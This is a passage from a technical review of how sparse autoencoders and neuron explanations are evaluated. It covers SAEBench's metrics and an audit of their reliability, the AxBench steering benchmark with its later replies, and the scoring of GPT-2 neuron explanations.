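A more realistic failure is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "pig" and one for "mammal". Both should be active on a text about pigs. The SAE can activate one fewer feature by turning "mammal" into "mammal, except pigs", which lowers the loss but makes the feature misleading. A feature for words that begin with S might likewise respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

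Reconstruction can also stop improving before the features are stable. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained with limited compute from different random seeds. Their reconstruction seemed to have converged, but their feature directions matched across seeds barely better than random directions would.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore scored SAEs on eight metrics. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and the results differed from the usual ranking by reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical values of L0. They did not combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

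### What the metrics measure

The audit covers six SAEBench metrics. Four use probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations or from SAE features.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few SAE features are enough to recognise a concept. For a concept such as "this text is in French", SAEBench finds the k features whose average values differ most between French and other texts. It then trains a probe on those k features alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, on subjects including professions, product reviews and programming languages. **Sae-probes**, which the maintainers added after publishing the paper, applies the same idea to 113 tasks and tunes each probe more carefully.

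**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether ablating a few features can remove an unwanted concept. Researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They ablate the N features most closely tied to gender and test the probe on a balanced set of people:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before).

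If the biased probe scores 60%, an unbiased one 95% and the repaired one 74%, then SCR = 14/35 = 0.4.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** tests whether different concepts correspond to different features. Researchers train a probe for each of several professions, then ablate the N features most important to one probe. The score is the accuracy that probe loses minus the average loss of the other probes. If ablating the "dentist" features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 3, the score is 0.12.

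**Automated interpretation** tests whether a short description can predict when a feature is active. A language model writes the description from example texts, and a language-model judge then uses it to predict which of 14 other texts activate the feature. Ten of the 14 are random texts. If none of these activates the feature, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time.

**RAVEL** tests whether researchers can change one fact about something without disturbing others. For example, they replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The cause score measures how often the model now places Paris in Japan, and the isolation score measures how often it still says that people there speak French. The "disentangle" score is the average of the two.

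### SAE probes against simple baselines

The sae-probes tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE probes outperform five kinds of ordinary probe, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. They expected SAEs to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled.

Picking the best SAE after seeing the test results would have favoured SAEs. The researchers instead chose a method for each task by its performance on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured it on test data. They did this once with only ordinary probes to choose from and once with SAE probes added. Under normal conditions, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance was slightly lower than with ordinary probes alone. With little data or unbalanced classes, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful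 improvement.

SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC (the same measure as MIB's AUROC) of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64 (0.5 is chance), because the feature tracked the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

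Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that a weak baseline was responsible, because the SAE probes in that work had combined features from every word of a text. When they combined features the same way but let ordinary probes read only the last word, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text.

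Sae-probes instead uses these tasks to compare SAEs with each other. An SAE can rank first in that comparison and still do worse than logistic regression.

### Rerunning the metrics on an unchanged SAE

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of SAEBench's metrics in three ways. Chanin had helped build SAEBench, in particular its measure of feature absorption, which is not one of the six.

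The first test measures noise. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE, a public one with about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, and changed only the random seed, so any difference between a metric's scores must come from the metric.

From the standard deviation s of the five scores, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can separate them. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of s√2. If s were known exactly, the usual 95% threshold would be 1.96 × s√2, or 2.77s. An estimate from five runs is itself uncertain, so the multiplier 1.96 rises to 2.776:

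minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
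| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose two SAEs differ by 0.02 on sparse probing. At k = 5, the gap exceeds the 0.012 threshold, so it is probably real. At k = 1, the threshold is 0.035, and the same gap could easily be noise. For TPP with N = 10, the threshold exceeds the average score.

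In the RAVEL results, the average score is much more stable than its two components. The cause score has a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018, yet their average varies by only 0.001. This is possible only if one tends to rise when the other falls. The overall score is therefore reliable here, but a single run isn't enough for a researcher who needs to know how well an SAE changes a fact, or how well it leaves other facts alone.

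The thresholds also depend on the SAE. On a smaller SAE for the same layer, sparse probing at k = 1 had a standard deviation of 0.004, which gives a threshold of about 0.016. A gap of 0.02 would exceed it.

Running each metric several times and averaging the results lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, the threshold is t × s√(2/S), where t depends on the number of runs. That is about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from the formula. On the larger SAE, five runs would lower the k = 1 threshold to about 0.013.

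A gap above the threshold shows that two particular SAEs differ on the metric, but not that one design is better. Retraining the same design with a new seed might change the score by more than the gap.

The threshold also doesn't cover differences in how researchers set up a metric. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedure for automated interpretation on two language models in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. For all four scoring methods they tried, the scores depended more on the procedure than on the SAE's design. Detection, which SAEBench uses, was the most stable of the four.

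### Following the metrics through training

The second test is whether scores rise during training and distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 checkpoints over 1.5 billion tokens of text.

Most scores rose with training, but TPP with N = 50 or more fell for all four SAEs. SCR with N = 10, the standard setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. A researcher using these metrics could conclude that training had made an SAE worse.

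Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the metrics are faulty. The argument assumes that the features improve during training, which nobody can check directly on a real language model. Training also rewards absorption, so some properties of the features could get worse while reconstruction improves. Still, for the same SAEs, TPP rose during training at small values of N and fell at large ones, so whether the metric improves with training depends on a setting that researchers choose largely for convenience.

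Chanin then trained a second group of SAEs that were much more alike. These were four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many partial feature lists they had to reconstruct from at each training step. Chanin trained each version from three seeds and divided the variation in each metric into three parts:

share due to version = V_version / (V_version + V_seed + V_snapshot).

V_version is the variance between the average scores of the four versions. V_seed is the variance between seeds of the same version, and V_snapshot is the variance between points in one training run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as the threshold for a reliable difference.

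Only seven of 34 metrics passed, counting each setting of k or N as a separate metric. Three of the seven measure reconstruction, and a fourth measures the share of features that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 and RAVEL's disentangle score. For sparse probing at k = 1, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%, so a comparison with one seed per version would mostly reflect the choice of seed.

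A metric may not separate the versions because they are equally good. But researchers usually compare small changes like these, and the result shows that they can't expect most SAEBench metrics to detect any benefit from such a change.

Chanin also checked whether the metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44 among the four very different SAEs and 0.08 among the four similar ones. Some disagreement is expected, since Karvonen and colleagues chose the metrics to measure different qualities. The correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10 for the similar SAEs is harder to explain, although chance can easily change a ranking of only four items.

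### Checking the metrics against known features

The third test checks whether the metrics are valid. Chanin ran it on artificial activations with known features, taken from the *SynthSAEBench* benchmark (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

The benchmark defines 16,384 true features, each with a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is the sum of the features that are active at that moment:

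x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it is inactive) and b is a constant. On average 34 features are active at once. Some are common and others rare, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "dog", can be active only when a general one, such as "animal", is active too. There are far more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap, as researchers believe they do in language models.

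An SAE sees only x. Because the true features are known, researchers can grade the SAE in two ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature and measures how closely their directions match.
- The F1 score measures whether an SAE feature is active at the same times as the true feature it matches best. It penalises both false alarms and misses.

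The results confirm that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn poor features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, taking the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. They reconstructed the activations best but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, but their MCC and F1 scores got worse. The extra flexibility of choosing features this way had helped them fit the overlap without finding the true directions.

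The gap that Kantamneni and colleagues found also appeared here. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.97. The comparison favours logistic regression, because SAEs are trained without those labels. But it shows that SAEs can fall short even when every feature is a linear direction, so their failures on language models don't necessarily mean that real features have a more complicated form.

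For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 features, on these data and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The test could not cover RAVEL or automated interpretation because they need real language. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the MCC.

| Metric | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
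| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing follows the MCC fairly well at every setting. But at k = 16, almost every SAE scored above 99% on single features while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the metric is of little use for distinguishing good SAEs from one another.

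SCR is reasonable at its standard setting of N = 10, but at N = 500 better SAEs tend to get worse scores. Chanin also scored a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR even at N = 10.

The evidence against TPP is more mixed. At N = 10, its score was unrelated to the MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1. But Chanin repeated the tests on three altered versions of the data, using a smaller set of SAEs that included the perfect one and some deliberately damaged ones. TPP's correlation with the MCC was 0.65 to 0.77 in these tests, compared with 0.18 on the original data when the perfect and damaged SAEs are included. TPP's noise on real SAEs is therefore a stronger reason to avoid it than its result on the original artificial data.

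### Damaged SAEs and the role of the decoder

Chanin also damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B to check whether its scores fell. One damaged copy kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the features, so each feature added the wrong direction back into the model. Another had random weights but the same average number of active features as the original.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
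|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Neither kind of probing nor automated interpretation detected the shuffled decoder, because they depend only on when features are active. RAVEL, SCR and TPP use the decoder, and their scores fell sharply. The two metrics that Chanin rejects can therefore detect a serious fault that sae-probes, the most reliable metric, cannot. This matters for editing or steering a model with SAE features, since both depend on the decoder.

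The scores for random weights are a baseline for judging trained SAEs. Untrained features reach an accuracy of 0.745 on sae-probes. For automated interpretation, the random SAE scores 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a judge could get by always answering "no".

### What the audit recommends

Chanin advises researchers to report reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's disentangle score, and to avoid SCR, TPP and the separate parts of RAVEL. Given the shuffled-decoder result, a paper that reports probing scores should also report at least reconstruction or RAVEL.

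Sae-probes did best among the metrics of feature quality. Chanin attributes this to its larger number of tasks, which makes the average depend less on any one task, and to its use of cross-validation to set the strength of each probe's penalty. Both explanations are plausible, but sae-probes differs from the original sparse probing in both respects, so comparing the two metrics can't show which matters more. Chanin suggests extending the other metrics with more datasets and more dependable probes.

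The audit weakens part of the original case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they led, along with sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs also had the best MCC and F1 on the standard artificial data. This supports the original conclusion, but not fully independently, because those data contain the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs were designed to capture. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary much more, the basic SAE design had the best MCC.

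No test on artificial data can show that a metric is valid for a language model. Real features may not be linear, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call their benchmark a minimum test. They reason that a design that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they don't. The training tests also cover only one layer of one language model.

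SAEBench has changed over time. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), the project's blog post, reports that further evaluations for version 1.0 in March 2025 altered some findings from the test version of three months earlier. According to SAEBench's software page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the code will keep changing as the libraries it depends on change, but a frozen copy is available that reproduces the paper's results. Researchers who compare their SAEBench scores with published ones need to check that both come from the same version and settings.

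## AxBench: whether sparse autoencoders can steer language models

SAEs are meant to let researchers steer a model by finding the feature for a concept and turning it up, so that the model brings the concept into its answers. AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025, compared SAEs with other steering methods, and prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs. Two later papers reported much better results with SAEs from the same public collection, but they tested a different selection of features and concepts than AxBench did, and prompting still scored higher in both.

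### Steering before AxBench

Steering is older than SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2016, when researchers computed directions for visual attributes and used them to alter an image generator's output. Language researchers took it up in 2022, and AI safety researchers began using it in late 2023. Most of these methods need examples of each concept, whereas SAEs seemed to offer thousands of ready-made directions without labelled data.

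The best-known demonstration came in 2024, when researchers at Anthropic used an SAE feature to steer a model towards talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that one feature can steer a model, but not how many others can or whether a prompt would have worked as well. Broader tests gave mixed results. Several found that steering with SAEs damaged the model's other abilities, while one reported that SAEs were a good way to stop a model from using regular expressions in code. Existing benchmarks compared few methods on small tasks, so Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a larger benchmark that included prompting and finetuning.

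### Concepts, texts and methods

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with short descriptions written by language models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Typical examples are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and a description of C++ syntax. Each concept is therefore the label of one SAE feature. If the label is wrong, the SAE is tested on a concept its feature doesn't represent, while the other methods can still learn the concept from examples.

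For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contain it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary ones. The test set also includes misleading texts that use a related word in another sense, such as one about a savings bank when the concept is river banks.

The main methods are:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells Gemma to bring in the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction.
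- **LoRA finetuning.** This trains a small set of added weights on the 72 answers that contain the concept.
- **Difference-in-means (DiffMean).** The steering direction w is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of 72 answers.
- **ReFT-r1.** This method, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. It scores each word by how far its activation h extends along w, counting negative values as zero. During training it adds w to every activation, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores, and adjusts w to make the example answers more probable.
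- **SAE.** The direction is the decoder direction of the feature that carries the label.
- **SAE-A.** The direction belongs to whichever feature best separates the 144 training texts, regardless of its label.

The detection test uses AUROC to measure how well each method separates texts with the concept from texts without it. In the steering test, Gemma answers ten ordinary user requests per concept while the researchers replace each activation h with h + αw. The strength α is a steering factor times the largest activation recorded for the concept. Prompting and finetuning have no steering factor, but for the other methods Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors, chose the best one for each concept on five of the requests, and reported the score on the other five.

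### Three ratings and a harmonic mean

GPT-4o-mini also judges the steered answers. It gives each one three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well the answer includes the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). Wu and colleagues had tried a single combined question, but the judge then tended to overlook a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

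score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

The last row, a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept, scores below an answer that is mediocre in every respect. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives real examples of this kind of scoring. With a "China" feature turned up, Gemma answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. A concert review that kept bringing up posters got 1 on all three ratings and scored 1 overall.

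The rule is reasonable for steering, since an answer that ignores either the concept or the user has failed. But it makes the total very sensitive to whether the judge gives a 0 or a 1.

### The 2025 result

The steering scores below run from 0 to 2. The averages cover all four layers.

| Method | Detection, average AUROC | Steering, average | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
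| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Full finetuning averaged 0.676, but that average covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts per layer. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were "not competitive" on either test.

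In the detection test, choosing a feature with labelled texts raised the SAEs' AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. So the SAEs usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but it often wasn't the one with the label. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so the test is fairly easy.

The same change did not improve steering, where SAE-A scored slightly below the plain SAE. A feature that reliably responds to a concept may have little influence on what the model writes. The gap between SAEs and DiffMean is also small in places, such as layer 31 of the larger model, where DiffMean won on 52% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

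Wu and colleagues themselves warned that Neuronpedia's descriptions are often about particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this at least partly explained why SAEs did poorly. The replies took up that point.

### Choosing features by what they make the model say

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to something in the input from features that push the model towards certain words. For example, a feature in an early layer responds to the word "primary". At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" in a later layer produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

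They detect the second kind with an output score:

1. Multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores. This gives the 20 words the feature should promote most.
2. Run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly.
3. Take the highest-ranked of the 20 words and compute (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.
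4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

Computing the output score takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. In random samples from all layers of both Gemma models, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Few features had both a high output score and a high score on the matching input measure.

Arad and colleagues took AxBench's concept-feature pairs for Gemma-2-9B, removed those with low output scores, and measured steering on the rest.

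| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, comparing the bottom row of the table with the top one. Much of that gain appeared before they filtered anything, including three quarters of the gain at layer 31. Within their own setup, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

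Several differences in the protocol could explain the higher starting point. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, took most instructions from other collections, and sampled less random text. They suggest that the instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. They also average each rating over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Suppose one fluent answer ignores the concept (0, 2, 2) and another ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2). AxBench scores both 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. For any set of ratings, averaging first gives a score at least as high as AxBench's.

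The other methods' scores come from AxBench, so they use the old judge and the old averaging. They also cover all 500 concepts at each layer, while the filtered SAE score covers only the concepts that survived filtering. With this advantage, SAEs scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) and reached 87% of its score at layer 20. At both layers, they scored below LoRA and about half as high as prompting.

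The filter is still a valid finding because its effect appears within a single protocol. It identifies features that can steer the model, but it doesn't help a user who wants to steer toward a particular concept if it removes that concept's feature.

Other ways of selecting features may work better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* chooses features by how much they change the model's next-word probabilities, and reports that this improved steering by 52.5% over the output score across three models. Among the features it selected, those that were easier to interpret steered no better than the rest. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of similar directions around a feature partly predicts how strongly that feature must be turned up. Features of one SAE evidently differ greatly in how well they steer, so an average score for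 "SAE steering" depends heavily on how researchers sample them.

### New labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag their own questions with words such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of words in a post on which the feature was active and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 occurrences and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags.

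Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 and gave the judge the tag as the concept. On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA. They had tuned the settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 is a fairer test of whether the method generalises. They describe choosing a separate steering strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept.

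Their controls are better than those in the earlier reply. They sampled 100 features at random, kept the Neuronpedia labels, and got scores close to AxBench's, so the rest of their setup can't explain the improvement. In another test, they used the old Neuronpedia labels for the features their method had selected. These features still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter, so part of the gain came from selecting features rather than rewording their labels.

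The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts. New labels like "baseball" are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier concepts don't fully explain the improvement. On the concept rating alone, SAE features scored close to prompting when the new labels were used, but far below it when Neuronpedia's were used. This is good evidence that the new labels describe the features' effects more accurately.

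Prompting still scored higher overall. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different collection of SAEs, so the result may not extend beyond Gemma. The paper's subtitle says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but its text claims only to nearly match AxBench's LoRA score.

The approaches differ in what they add to the SAE:

| Approach | Source of the concept | How the feature is chosen | Added supervision |
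|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, SAE | Neuronpedia label | The feature with that label | None |
| AxBench, SAE-A | Neuronpedia label | Best at separating example texts | 144 labelled texts per concept |
| Arad and colleagues | Neuronpedia label | The feature with that label, unless its output score is low | None |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Users' tags | Best match with a tag, then an output-score filter | Tagged posts, and settings tuned on steering results |

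Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure as a whole is supervised, so its cost belongs in a comparison with methods that need 144 examples per concept.

### Problems with the judge

All these scores depend on a language model's ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against five people who each rated 30 steered answers. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, and the correlation among the people was 0.57. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was close. *MetaSteer* (2026) found agreement of about 0.70 between the same judge model and one annotator on 50 answers.

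Some of the judge's errors are systematic. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), people often gave 1 for following the instruction where the judge gave 2. In many of these cases, the answer merely elaborated on the request, for example by defining "belief" when the user had asked for an explanation of a particular belief. Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the judge scored too low. It gave 0 for the concept when a model with a "Spain" feature turned up wrote a Spanish comment in a piece of code, and when an answer was about horses and the concept was cavalry. Because the scores are combined with a harmonic mean, a mistaken 0 for the concept makes the overall score 0.

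For some concepts, the ratings may conflict by design. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left concepts about punctuation and function words out of its human study because successful steering looks the same as damaged text. An answer full of semicolons should get 2 for a semicolon concept and a low rating for fluency. Such concepts are a particular problem for a benchmark built on SAE labels, because these labels often describe individual words and symbols.

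GPT-4o-mini also writes AxBench's positive examples, writes its steering prompts and rates the results. Supervised methods learn concepts from these examples and SAEs do not, so the ratings could favour supervised methods. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. In a small trial with Danish students, Jørgensen and Hansen found that people gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini, but found no clear bias towards any method.

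### Which parts of the ranking survive

AxBench tested a combination of an SAE, an automatic label and the rule "use the feature with that label". Two later studies support the low score it reported for that combination. Jørgensen and Hansen reproduced the score with random Neuronpedia features. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including both of AxBench's SAE versions, on 500 Neuronpedia concepts with new training data. Their table for Gemma-2-2B lists only methods that raised the AxBench-style score by at least 0.1, and neither SAE version appears in it.

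Some SAE features can steer, and both replies found ways to identify them, so the results don't support the broader claim that SAE features can't steer. No one has yet tested whether an SAE with good feature selection can match DiffMean or ReFT-r1 on concepts that someone else has chosen. A fair test would fix the concepts in advance, give every method the same labelled examples, and count a concept as a failure if the SAE has no usable feature for it. Neither reply did this. SAE-A comes closest because it searched for an SAE feature matching each given concept, but it chose features by how well they detected the concept, which the later work shows is a poor guide to how well they steer.

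Prompting has outperformed SAEs in every comparison so far, although Jørgensen and Hansen consider it an unfair baseline because Gemma was trained to follow instructions. Their objection matters to someone who wants to know what an SAE has learned, but not to someone who just wants the model to mention baseball.

Later results have changed other parts of AxBench's ranking. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B with AxBench's judge model and prompts, while Wu and colleagues had reported about 0.64. Claims that a method is as good as LoRA therefore compare it with one early LoRA setup. Supervised steering vectors, which use a learned direction, came last in AxBench with 0.001 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. In Yang and colleagues' study, they raised the concept rating by 0.71, more than twice as much as DiffMean did.

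Prompting also no longer has the highest score on AxBench. Yang and colleagues report a higher score for A-PSR, which learns directions at every layer and varies their strength from word to word. They then measured 11 kinds of side effect, including losses in mathematics, factual knowledge and safety, and found that any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had worse side effects.

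## Counting understandable neurons: from 1.7% to about 90%

AxBench depended on labels that a language model had written for SAE features. OpenAI researchers had popularised this kind of labelling in 2023, when they applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL and counted about 1.7% of them as understandable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, estimated that roughly 90% of the units examined in a newer model have one main job. The two figures come from different models, units, tools and definitions of success. Cammarata now estimates about 70% for GPT-2 XL itself, so much of the rise came from the way researchers counted.

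A neuron here is a single unit inside an MLP block. Many researchers came to believe that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mix of unrelated things, which SAEs are meant to separate. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. If most neurons have only one meaning, there is less need for SAEs.

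### The 2023 score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises their procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts on which the neuron is very active, each 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some new excerpts. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10. This step is called simulation.
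3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Correlation ignores scale. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 0, predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 0 get a perfect score of 1. Predictions of 0, 5, 5 and 0, which contain one false alarm, score 0.58.

Most neurons scored poorly, with an average of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI's summary of the work, *language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises the count about fivefold, to about 5,200 neurons, which gives the 1.7% figure. At a score of 0.7, a description accounts for roughly half of the variation in a neuron's activations (0.7² = 0.49).

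A neuron can also score low because the explainer model described it poorly. OpenAI found that more capable explainer models got higher average scores, that scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well enough for GPT-4 to predict their activations, not an estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning.

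### High scores that prove little

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the top-scoring descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They tested whether each neuron was active on all texts about the described concept and on no others. Errors were common in both directions (precision 0.64, recall 0.50). They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the neurons carried the concept causally, and found little or no effect.

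The correlation itself has a weakness, because a predictor can score well without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8 on one four-token excerpt and 0 throughout another of the same length. A predictor that gives every token its excerpt's average activation would predict 2 for every token in the first excerpt and 0 for every token in the second. The correlation between these predictions and the true activations is 0.38, well above the 2023 average.

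*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested this kind of predictor on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. The predictor outscored GPT-4's simulation, even though it worked only at the level of whole excerpts. It needs the true activations, so it can't replace a description, but its result shows that a correlation pooled over excerpts can't establish that a description picks out the right words.

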